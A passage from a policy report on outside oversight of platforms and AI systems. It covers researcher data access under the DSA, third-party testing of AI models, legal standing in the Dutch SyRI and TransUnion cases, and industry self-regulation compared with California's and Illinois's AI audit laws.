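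Access can stay restricted, but these problems suggest that some requests should face lighter vetting than others. The Irish regulator considers anonymous totals less risky than personal records, and 45 percent of the respondents expected to ask for totals or summary statistics. A short procedure for such requests would give reviewers more time for applications for people's viewing histories.

### What the public gets back

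A vetted researcher's findings must be free to the public, so the club is supposed to produce a public good. Other researchers can build on a good study of what TikTok recommends to children, regulators can use it against TikTok, and parents who never read it may benefit. But regulators had approved no applications by September 2026, so the scheme had not yet given the public any findings.

Outsiders will have trouble checking the findings, because vetted researchers may not share the data with other researchers or with peer reviewers. Anyone who wants to repeat the analysis needs a new application, and so does the original team if it wants to add a member or use the same data for another project. These restrictions protect users' privacy but create more work for regulators. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that research on highly sensitive data may need new forms of peer review. Journals could,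 for example, appoint a few reviewers whom the regulator approves along with the research team.

The data also comes from the companies that researchers are studying. Alamercery recommended checking it against advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents. Experience with existing research interfaces suggests this will be necessary. Studies described by Stravato Emes found that these interfaces left out about half of what users saw on Instagram's Explore page and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. She adds that even complete records would show only what a platform displayed, not how it affected people. To study those effects, researchers need help from users, who can donate their data and describe their experiences.

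### Testing AI models before release

Article 40 will soon apply to an AI service. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 because it can search the web, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Researchers should then be able to ask the Irish regulator for internal data on how ChatGPT affects, say, elections or the mental health of minors. But the DSA covers only services that people already use. Outsiders who want to test an AI model before its release need the developer's permission, and each developer has been free to choose whom it admits.

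Some testers are government institutes. In August 2024, the American institute now called CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and Britain's AISI jointly tested a model from each company. Governments choose the institutes' staff, so the institutes depend less on any company's goodwill than a private contractor does. But the agreements were voluntary, and a tester has a reason to avoid disputes with a company that can refuse it access next time. The two institutes published reports on the tests, but institutes can't publish everything, because a detailed account of a dangerous ability could help someone use it.

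Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research negotiate their terms with each company. After testing GPT-5 in 2025, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR explained that OpenAI had shared sensitive information, and that none of the other reports on METR's website had needed such approval. The evaluator seems to learn more in exchange for some of its freedom to tell others. That may be worthwhile if the company fixes what the evaluator finds, but readers can't know what a report would have contained if the company hadn't had to approve it.

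In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and host embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported that month. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and notice problems that a short test of the finished product would miss. But an evaluator who works with a company's staff every day may come to share their view of what counts as a problem.

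These evaluators' independence will depend largely on who can appoint and dismiss them, and on whether they can publish a finding over the company's objection. The DSA gives a public authority the power to appoint and dismiss, and it requires publication. The Commission selects the members of the EU AI Act's scientific panel, so public appointment is possible for AI too. A company that controlled both the appointments and the reports would still get useful advice, but the public would have little reason to rely on it.

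The number of qualified people may limit all these arrangements. A few organisations, including AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo Research, do much of the outside testing that leading developers report, and their specialists' time is rival. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 people in the world could do the job well and ten companies each wanted two of them full-time. Half of them would then be unavailable to everyone else, including regulators and smaller developers. Training more evaluators would help, but people learn this work best by testing unreleased models, and companies prefer to give that access to evaluators who have done it before.

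## Who may sue: the Dutch SyRI case and its contrasts

Vetted researchers and outside evaluators can find faults in a system, but they can't make anyone fix them. A judge can order a company or a government to change a system, but will normally hear a claim only from someone with standing, the legal right to bring it. A court may therefore refuse to hear a claim from someone who can prove that an automated system is unlawful.

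### How SyRI chose people to investigate

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to detect benefit, allowance and tax fraud. It grew out of earlier projects, including one in which officials used water consumption to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. SyRI got its own legal basis in 2014, and the government then launched five projects, all in what it called problem districts.

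The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) sets out how a project worked.

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the minister of social affairs to apply SyRI.
2. An agency replaced names with codes and linked the bodies' files. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them.
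3. A risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for more improbable ones. Anyone above a set threshold became a potential hit.
4. Analysts at a government inspectorate examined the decoded data, removed false hits and decided whom to report.
5. The minister sent a risk report to the participating bodies, which could then investigate the person.

Warning signs included a bank balance that had grown enormously within a year and evidence that two benefit recipients registered at different addresses were living together. A risk report could stay on file for two years, and the law didn't require anyone to tell the person about it. People could ask whether the register contained a report on them, but few would have known to ask.

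The government said SyRI used a simple decision tree and did not learn from data. The judges couldn't check this because the government kept the model and its warning signs secret, arguing that people might otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection.

### Whom the judges admitted

Seven claimants sued the Dutch state in March 2018, and a trade union later joined them.

| Claimant | Decision | Reason |
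|---|---|---|
| NJCM (a human-rights lawyers' group), Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten and Privacy First | Admitted | Their statutes allow them to defend the general interest in court |
| An association of psychotherapy practices | Admitted | It defends patients' privacy, and SyRI might process data about them |
| The national council of benefit clients | Refused | It had no legal personality |
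| Two authors | Refused | They showed no concrete link between SyRI and their own lives |
| FNV, a trade union federation | Allowed to support the others | It made no claims of its own |

The two authors argued, correctly, that SyRI could process almost anybody's data, but the judges wanted facts that plausibly connected it to these two people. Most people had no way of getting such facts, because the government didn't have to tell them that it had used their data. The judges later counted this secrecy against the government. Somebody from a targeted district might have done better, because the government had to announce each project in its official gazette.

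In Citizens v. Plasterk, an earlier case about the bulk exchange of raw data, a court in The Hague was less strict and let the citizens sue as well as the organisations, according to Privacy First.

The exclusion of the client council is harder to defend. Its members represented people who dealt with the benefit agencies, so it was probably closer to SyRI's targets than anyone else in the case. Its exclusion made little difference, because one lawyer represented all the claimants and the union and could still make the same arguments. But if the council had sued alone, the judges would have rejected the case without examining SyRI.

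### A ruling for people who never sued

The court accepted most of the government's account of its aims. It agreed that fraud was a pressing problem, citing undisputed estimates of €153 million in social-security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* found this part somewhat disappointing. The court also accepted that linking files and using risk profiles can be lawful.

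The court found that the SyRI law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life to prevent fraud, but it must strike a fair balance, and the court held that the law was too opaque and too hard to verify to do so. The law gave no information on how the risk model worked or how officials had validated it. Each public body judged for itself whether its data were necessary, and nobody independent reviewed a project as a whole before it began. An advisory group reviewed the plans, but its advice wasn't binding and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

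The claimants also argued that SyRI stigmatised poor neighbourhoods. The court saw a risk that the model would link fraud to low income or an immigrant background, though it did not find that this had happened. It concluded that nobody outside the government could tell whether the safeguards had removed the risk. In this report's terms, the law failed because it left outsiders without the information they needed to oversee the system.

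The court ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect on the four admitted organisations or the people whose interests they represent. One of the four, Privacy First, represents all citizens of the Netherlands, so a family in Rotterdam that had never heard of the case got the same protection as the organisations that had spent nearly two years on it. The government did not appeal.

This protection was a public good, and the case shows how hard it is to pay for one. The court ordered the state to repay the claimants €3,250.51 in costs, including €1,900.50 for lawyers at a standard rate, but their real costs were almost certainly much higher. Millions of people benefited without contributing, and no single resident would have had a financial reason to sue. Organisations with members and donors can partly overcome this free-rider problem, which is a good argument for letting them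 bring cases.

The court refused some of the claimants' requests. It would not make the government publish its risk models, because another type of court could hear that request. It also would not order the destruction of all SyRI data, because it thought that decision depended too much on individual circumstances. People who wanted their own data erased would have had to pursue that themselves.

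### TransUnion and the 6,332 alerts that nobody sent

TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, sold lenders a product that warned them if a customer might be on a government list of terrorists and other security threats. The product matched people by name alone, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* reports, so it flagged people who merely shared a name with someone on the list. Sergio Ramirez found out that it had flagged him when a car dealer refused to sell him a car in 2011.

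Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that requires credit bureaus to take reasonable care over accuracy and lets consumers sue bureaus that don't. A jury awarded more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million, according to National Review.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that most of these people could not claim damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent misleading reports on only 1,853 of them to potential creditors during the period the suit covered. Only those people had standing to claim damages for the false alerts, although TransUnion's files on the other 6,332 contained the same alert.

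Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that Congress can create a legal right, but a breach of that right isn't enough for a federal suit. The claimant must also have suffered a concrete harm, similar to one that courts have traditionally remedied. Telling a lender that somebody may be a terrorist resembles defamation, but defamation requires communicating the statement to a third party. According to the Federalist Society's summary, both sides agreed that TransUnion had not sent the other 6,332 people's reports to creditors in that period.

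The majority's underlying reason was the separation of powers. In its view, enforcing the law in general is a job for the executive, which answers to voters. If uninjured people could sue whenever a company broke a rule, they would take over part of that job without answering to anyone.

Justice Clarence Thomas, usually one of the most conservative justices, dissented with the three liberal ones. He argued that courts had historically let people sue over a violation of their own legal rights even if it did no further damage. They required proof of damage only when someone sued over a duty owed to the public as a whole. TransUnion owed its duty of care to each consumer, so in his view all 8,185 could sue. Justice Elena Kagan added that the Court had never before ruled that the Constitution forbids a suit by a specific group of people whom Congress had allowed to sue.

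The justices also disagreed about risk. TransUnion sent out false alerts about 1,853 of 8,185 people, or 23 percent, in only seven months. If that rate had continued, the chance that a given person's alert would reach a lender within three years would have been

1 − (1 − 0.226)^(36/7) ≈ 73%

This assumes that everyone applied for credit equally often and that TransUnion never corrected its files. Even so, it is a substantial risk to dismiss as no injury. The majority replied that a risk may justify an order to prevent harm, but not damages for harm that hasn't happened. Impact Fund's *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action* explains this distinction from a critical point of view.

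The majority's position makes sense if damages exist only to compensate people, since someone whose false alert was never sent to anyone may have lost nothing. It makes less sense if damages are also supposed to make companies careful, because a company that pays only for errors that reach a lender has less reason to remove the others from its files. At the appeals court's average of about $4,900 a person, paying only the 1,853 would cost TransUnion about $9 million instead of $40 million. The comparison is rough because the award also covered claims about letters that TransUnion had sent to consumers.

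Inside Class Actions' *Supreme Court Confirms That Every Class Member Must Have Article III Standing* (2021) predicted that the ruling would make it harder to bring class actions over breaches that cause no concrete harm. But the constitutional limit applies only to federal courts, and Justice Thomas pointed out that consumers might take such claims to state courts instead.

The American court turned away thousands of identified people whom a company had wrongly flagged. In the SyRI case, the Dutch court struck down a law without hearing from anyone SyRI had flagged. The outcomes differed partly because the Dutch organisations wanted to stop a system and the Americans wanted money. The Dutch judges also turned away individuals who couldn't show a personal link.

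### Routes open in late 2026

Europe and the United States have passed AI laws since these rulings, but few of these laws let an affected person sue.

| Route | Who may use it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint under Article 85 of the EU AI Act | Any person or organisation | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act | Someone affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | Applies since 2 August 2026 on paper, with practical effect uncertain until December 2027 |
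| EU representative action | Organisations approved by a member state | Covers the AI Act since 27 July 2026 |
| AI Liability Directive | People harmed by AI | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Texas law on AI | The state's attorney general | In force since 1 January 2026 |

The current text of Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the responsible national authority, even if the system has never affected them. The two authors in the SyRI case would have qualified easily. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account, so the complainant can't insist on an investigation or compensation. Some people may not know where to complain. In summer 2026, only a few countries had told the European Commission which authority would be their contact point, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation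 Timeline*.

Article 86 gives a stronger right, but to fewer people. If an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those used in hiring, education and access to essential services, but excluding those that run critical infrastructure.

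The legal text leaves unclear when this right becomes useful. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed much of the AI Act, did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. A company could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. An affected person could reply that Annex III already lists the systems and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

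The duty to tell people that such a system has helped to decide their case also starts only in December 2027. This recreates a problem raised about SyRI, because people rarely ask for an explanation when they don't know a system was used. The Act will generally apply to high-risk systems already in use only after a significant change in their design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. In the meantime, European data-protection law gives people some right to an explanation of fully automated decisions.

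Representative actions come closest to the SyRI model. Under an EU directive of 2020, approved organisations can sue companies on behalf of consumers, either to stop a breach or to obtain compensation. To stop a breach, they don't have to prove that any consumer lost money. The directive covers only breaches of the laws on its list. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the article adding the AI Act to that list has applied since 27 July 2026. For now, these organisations can enforce few AI Act rules. They can act on banned practices and, since August, on duties such as the labelling of AI-generated content, which *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the main new focus for companies. They couldn't use the directive against another SyRI, because the directive covers how traders treat consumers, not how governments treat benefit claimants.

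The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people prove their claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised directive on defective products covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for losing a job or a benefit because of a biased score.

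### When only the attorney general may sue

Several American states let only the attorney general enforce their AI laws. The Texas law bans, among other things, developing an AI system with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against people. A resident who suspects a violation can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under the law. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a problem before suing. Colorado's 2024 AI act, which legislators then postponed, also reserved enforcement for the attorney general. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models likewise lets only the attorney general seek penalties for breaking its safety rules.

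These laws don't stop people from suing under older ones. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and that every employer rejected him. He sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2024, the judge let Mobley argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she allowed his age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. Neither decision settled whether the software discriminates.

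Mobley has little trouble with standing, because losing a job opportunity is a concrete harm. He also benefits from anti-discrimination laws that have for decades let individuals sue. Someone who thinks an AI company has broken a new safety rule but can't yet show an injury has no comparable way to sue.

### How wide the gate should be

The case for broad standing rests on the gap between what a claimant gains and what everyone gains. Ignoring attitudes to risk, a claimant who cares only about money sues if

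p × b > c

where p is the chance of winning, b is what the claimant would receive and c is the cost of the case. For society, the case is worth bringing if

p × S > c + k

where S is the value to everyone of correcting the system and k is the harm done by delaying other cases. Suppose that a correction is worth €1 to each of a million people, the chance of winning is 50 percent, the case costs €40,000 and the delays cost €10,000. (All these figures are invented.) The case is worth €500,000 to society and costs €50,000, but nobody would spend €40,000 for half a chance at €1. Letting an organisation sue for all of them makes such a case possible.

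The same conditions show how broad standing can produce too many suits. Once a court has corrected the system, another case about the same defect corrects nothing new, so its S is zero. If the claimant could win €200,000 in damages, the case would still be worth bringing. The compensation may be fair to the claimant, but the case would take up the court's time. In a court that is already close to capacity, one more case can delay others by far more than its own length. AI tools that write legal filings have also made it cheaper to start a case.

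If an ill-prepared claimant loses, the ruling may also set a precedent that hurts everyone with a better case. A single public enforcer can choose the strongest case, gather evidence that private claimants can't get and avoid conflicting orders from different courts. Companies find it easier to comply with one consistent interpretation of the law.

But a single enforcer has a limited number of lawyers and may owe its budget or its election to people who would rather leave a company alone. Such an enforcer is least suitable when the government runs the system. In the SyRI case, the state was the defendant, and its officials had designed the secrecy that the court objected to. An American attorney general often defends the state's agencies in court, so people harmed by an agency's software can't safely rely on that office to sue for them.

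A reasonable compromise would be to let more people sue to correct a system than to seek money. The majority in TransUnion left some room for this by accepting that people at risk of harm can seek an order to prevent it. Damages create most of the incentive for duplicate suits, so requiring proof of personal harm from claimants who seek damages would prevent many of these suits while still allowing a case like SyRI. A court could also combine suits that ask for the same correction, much as the court in The Hague heard seven claimants in one proceeding.

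Courts can screen organisations as well. The Netherlands tightened its rules in 2020, after the SyRI claimants had sued, and an organisation must now generally show that it is representative, properly governed and able to pay for the case. This keeps out groups that exist mainly to collect fees, though judges can relax the requirements for idealistic claims. But people then depend on some organisation taking an interest in their problem. Several established groups supported the cause of privacy, but people wronged by obscure software may have no one to sue for them.

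## Industry bodies as overseers: nuclear operators and California's AI law

Courts mostly step in after a system has harmed somebody. An industry could pay inspectors to find the fault first, and it often has the experts and money that public authorities lack. A self-regulatory organisation is a body through which an industry sets and enforces rules for its own members. Companies may go easy on themselves, as the chemical industry seems to have done. Nuclear operators mostly did not, and the contrast helps in judging the AI law California enacted in September 2026.

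### Why companies join, and why they cheat

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash treat voluntary programmes as clubs. Members bear the cost of following rules stricter than the law and in return share a reputation that outsiders lack. That reputation is a club good. Buchanan's rule for the size of a club depends on crowding, but bad members harm a reputation more than large numbers do, so the club has to select members carefully and stop them from shirking.

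If the reputation is worth B a year to a company and following the rules costs C, the company gains by joining when B is larger than C. Once it has joined, it could keep the reputation and ignore the rules. Following them pays only if

q × L > C

where q is the chance that the club catches a shirker and L is what the shirker then loses. Suppose that B is $1 million and C is $600,000. (The figures are invented.) If the only penalty is to lose the reputation for a year, L is $1 million and the club has to catch more than 60 percent of shirkers. If a shirker also pays $9 million more for insurance, catching 6 percent is enough. Without inspections q is zero, so members who care only about money will shirk. Customers eventually notice, the reputation loses its value and the honest members have little reason to stay.

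Potoski and Prakash tested the theory on about 3,700 American facilities, some of which had joined ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits. They found that joining improved compliance with government regulations. However, well-run facilities may be more likely to join, and although Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this, their correction may not have fully removed the bias.

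### The nuclear operators' institute

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but nobody had made sure operators elsewhere learned from it. By the end of 1979, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

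Joseph Rees called his book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because another serious accident anywhere might have turned the public against every plant in the country. Each company's investment therefore depended on the worst operator. INPO gave the better operators a way to put pressure on the others.

1. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends around two weeks at a plant, watching people work.
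2. INPO gives its findings to the company and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.
3. At a yearly meeting, INPO shows the ratings to the chief executives of all the companies.
4. The industry's mutual insurer requires plant owners to belong to INPO, and a poor rating can raise their premiums.
5. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, keeps its own inspectors at the plants and can shut a plant down.

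The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the other steps depend on the last one. INPO had criticised the plant for years. In March 1987, the NRC closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its senior management was to blame, and the company's two top executives left within months. Rees emphasises INPO's power to bring this about, but the company had ignored INPO's criticism until the NRC closed the plant.

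American reactors produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000, mainly because they spent less time out of service. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but we can't say how much. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and changes in the electricity market later rewarded companies for running their plants reliably. INPO and the NRC also both missed severe corrosion at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

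INPO keeps its reports and ratings from the public, which makes people more candid. A shift supervisor will probably tell a visiting engineer about a near miss if the story stays within the industry, but not if it may end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. An executive may also accept a bad rating in front of his peers that he would fight in public. But a family living next to a badly rated plant can't find out its rating. In 1984, a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for safety reports that INPO had given the agency. A federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them in 1992, largely because a regulator that publishes what companies volunteer may stop receiving it.

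INPO's findings are therefore a club good, though they help produce safety, which is a public good. The secrecy is easier to accept because NRC staff can read INPO's plant reports and the NRC publishes its own inspection reports.

INPO is also expensive. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, and in 2011 it reported that INPO had a staff of about 400 and an annual budget of almost $100 million. With 65 plant sites in the country, that was about six people and $1.5 million per site. The companies pay through membership dues, so a company that dislikes its rating can't hire a more lenient inspector.

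Some of INPO's advantages are hard to copy. In its early years, most of its members had regional monopolies, so they could help one another without losing customers. Many of INPO's leaders had served in the US Navy's nuclear programme and shared its strict habits. AI companies compete for the same customers, and they disagree about how dangerous their products are.

### Responsible Care, without inspectors

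The chemical industry had its own disaster in 1984, when a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's main trade association later adopted Responsible Care, a programme of codes on matters such as pollution, transport and accident prevention, and made it a condition of membership. But for about the first decade, companies assessed their own progress with no outside check required, and the association did not expel members for falling short.

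Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured the result in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Their sample covered about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They took each facility's emissions from a federal register, weighted them by toxicity, and compared the total with the amount expected for a facility of its size and industry. They also examined which companies joined and whether members improved faster than non-members.

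Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join. The industry as a whole became cleaner during those years, but members improved no faster than non-members, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly. This is what the condition above predicts when q is close to zero. Members' emissions may have been harder to cut, which would explain some of the difference but not the lack of any visible benefit.

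Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in 2013 that members' plants polluted about 16 percent more than comparable plants, but in a separate paper they found that the programme had reduced accidents by about two thirds. An explosion destroys a company's own plant, so the company has reason to follow good advice on accidents even if nobody checks, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. AI developers may similarly take more care over security, because their own models could be stolen, than over harms to other people.

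A government can also give an industry body legal power, as with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Federal law requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to join, so a firm can't avoid supervision by leaving. FINRA examines its members, can fine or expel them, and posts brokers' disciplinary records online. Members pay for it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and reviews its penalties. Delegation also has legal limits. In 2024, an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the Commission had reviewed the case.

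### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Under these laws, the state decides which private firms may inspect AI companies. Neither law creates an industry body like INPO. The table is based on the enacted texts, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Anyone who audits the controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI | Auditors who want a higher status, as "independent verification organizations" |
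| Who admits them | California's Government Operations Agency, through a register | The same agency, by designation |
| What applicants provide | A description of their services and methods, and the basis for any claims of accuracy | Evidence of expertise in AI risks, qualified staff and control of conflicts of interest |
| Who pays for an audit | Normally the audited company; auditors also pay a registration fee | The company may pay market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result |
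| What becomes public | Auditors' registration details | The requirements and criteria for designation |
| Deadline in the law | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |

Newsom shortened the deadlines nine days later. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the agency must publish the criteria for verifiers by May 2027 and complete key work on the register by December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

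Joining the register takes little more than filing the documents and paying the fee, and the law doesn't require the agency to test an auditor's competence first. The agency can investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after a warning and a chance to fix the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead, and their own board investigates complaints about them.

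The rules on independence are stricter. Auditors may not judge their own work or assign someone who had a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version forbids this only during the audit, so an auditor could join the company right after giving it a favourable report.

SB 813 comes closer to selective admission, because verifiers have to show expertise and the agency can suspend them. But only the verifiers are designated, and an AI company doesn't have to meet any standard to hire one.

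### A reason to hire an auditor, and a reason not to

Neither law requires an AI company to order an audit. The incentive to order one is a provision in SB 813 that makes an audit done to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in lawsuits over harm from AI. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the provision's exact meaning unclear but suggests courts may treat such an audit as a mitigating factor.

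Earlier versions of the bill offered developers much more legal protection. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the March 2025 version gave developers civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model. A later version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. The legislature dropped that as well. Strong protection would have persuaded more companies to join, but if the verifiers had proved lenient, injured people would have lost their claims and gained very little safety.

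The weak version could discourage companies from being audited. An auditor under AB 1405 has to list the faults it finds, and an injured person who obtained the report could use it to show that the company knew about them. A company that expects a clean report therefore has more to gain from an audit than one that expects the auditor to find faults. Responsible Care had the opposite problem, because it required little of its members and attracted heavy polluters.

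Some companies will need auditors anyway, because SB 1119, which Newsom signed a day later, requires independent child-safety audits of chatbot operators (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company, and neither law requires anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so a company could keep a bad report to itself. Designated verifiers must report every year to the agency and the legislature, but only on matters such as their methods, governance and funding. Californians will be able to find out who may audit AI companies but not what the auditors found, unless the company discloses it or another law requires disclosure. INPO's findings are also secret, but other chief executives see the ratings, the insurer uses them and the NRC can read the reports.

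Who chooses the auditor matters at least as much, because an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result still hopes for next year's contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

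The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. AI audits also require more judgement than pollution readings, which probably makes leniency harder to detect. The finding counts against the part of California's design that lets companies choose their own auditors. The state could fix this by assigning registered auditors to companies and collecting the fees, without hiring inspectors itself.

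Anthropic proposed something similar in June 2026. *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the company's call for government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. Anthropic also wants evaluators to publish their reviews, with limited exceptions for confidential information.

### Illinois, the Forum and the White House Accord

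In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which would make audits compulsory, and the governor signalled that he would sign it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would get access to all the material it reasonably needs and would report any important departure from the bill's requirements. The state's attorney general and emergency-management agency could read the reports, and companies would have to publish summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

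This supplies a duty to take part and a public authority that sees the findings, both of which California's two laws lack. The companies would still choose their auditors and write much of what the auditors check, so a developer that promises little in its framework can easily comply with it.

The Frontier Model Forum resembles a different part of INPO's work, the sharing of information among operators. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and flaws in their models. The operators at Three Mile Island might have learned about the problem with the valve from such an exchange. The information is non-rival, and customers benefit if another company's warning prevents an attack. But the agreement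 provides for no inspections or ratings, and competitors have reason to keep quiet about embarrassing weaknesses. Competition law also makes them careful about what they tell each other.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a promise to the president, signed on 29 September 2026 by Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. He called it morally binding, according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An outside auditor could raise q, the chance of catching a shirker. L would depend on how much a company fears embarrassment or the president's displeasure, and his displeasure may have little to do with safety.

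| Arrangement | Must companies take part? | Who inspects them? | What can a bad result cost them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | In practice, because of insurance | INPO staff and people from other plants | Standing among peers, higher premiums, attention from a regulator that can close the plant |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Only to stay in the trade association | Nobody from outside | Very little |
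| FINRA | Yes, by law | FINRA staff | Fines, expulsion and a public record |
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | No | An auditor the company hires | Possibly a weaker position in a lawsuit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, for the largest developers | An auditor the company hires | Bad publicity, and attention from the attorney general |
| Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement | No | Nobody | Nothing |
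| White House Accord | No | An external auditor | Embarrassment |

### Foundations or a seal of approval

Supporters of California's laws start with the conflict of interest when companies assess themselves. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that technical rules written into a statute may be obsolete before they take effect, so it is better to have experts keep updating them. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, liked that the scheme was voluntary and flexible.

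The best argument for the laws is that California needs people who can audit AI systems before it requires audits. Its legislators had repeatedly proposed compulsory AI audits and then removed them from their bills. When trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, they wrote that AI auditing hardly existed as a profession and lacked standards, rules of conduct and the resources for such complex work. A register with rules of conduct is a start for a legislature that wants to require audits in 2029. But the register's fees pay only for running it, and neither law funds training for auditors, although experienced ones are already scarce.

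The industry's criticism was mostly about duplication and expertise. TechNet, a trade association, warned that Ohio and Connecticut were working on similar schemes, so companies might face conflicting best practices. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that the bill's seven-member commission could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and the other fields that use AI. The legislature responded to the Chamber's complaint by removing the commission. The agency now has to consider existing standards and consult working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The groups bring in knowledge that officials lack, but they also let the companies influence the standards that auditors will apply to them.

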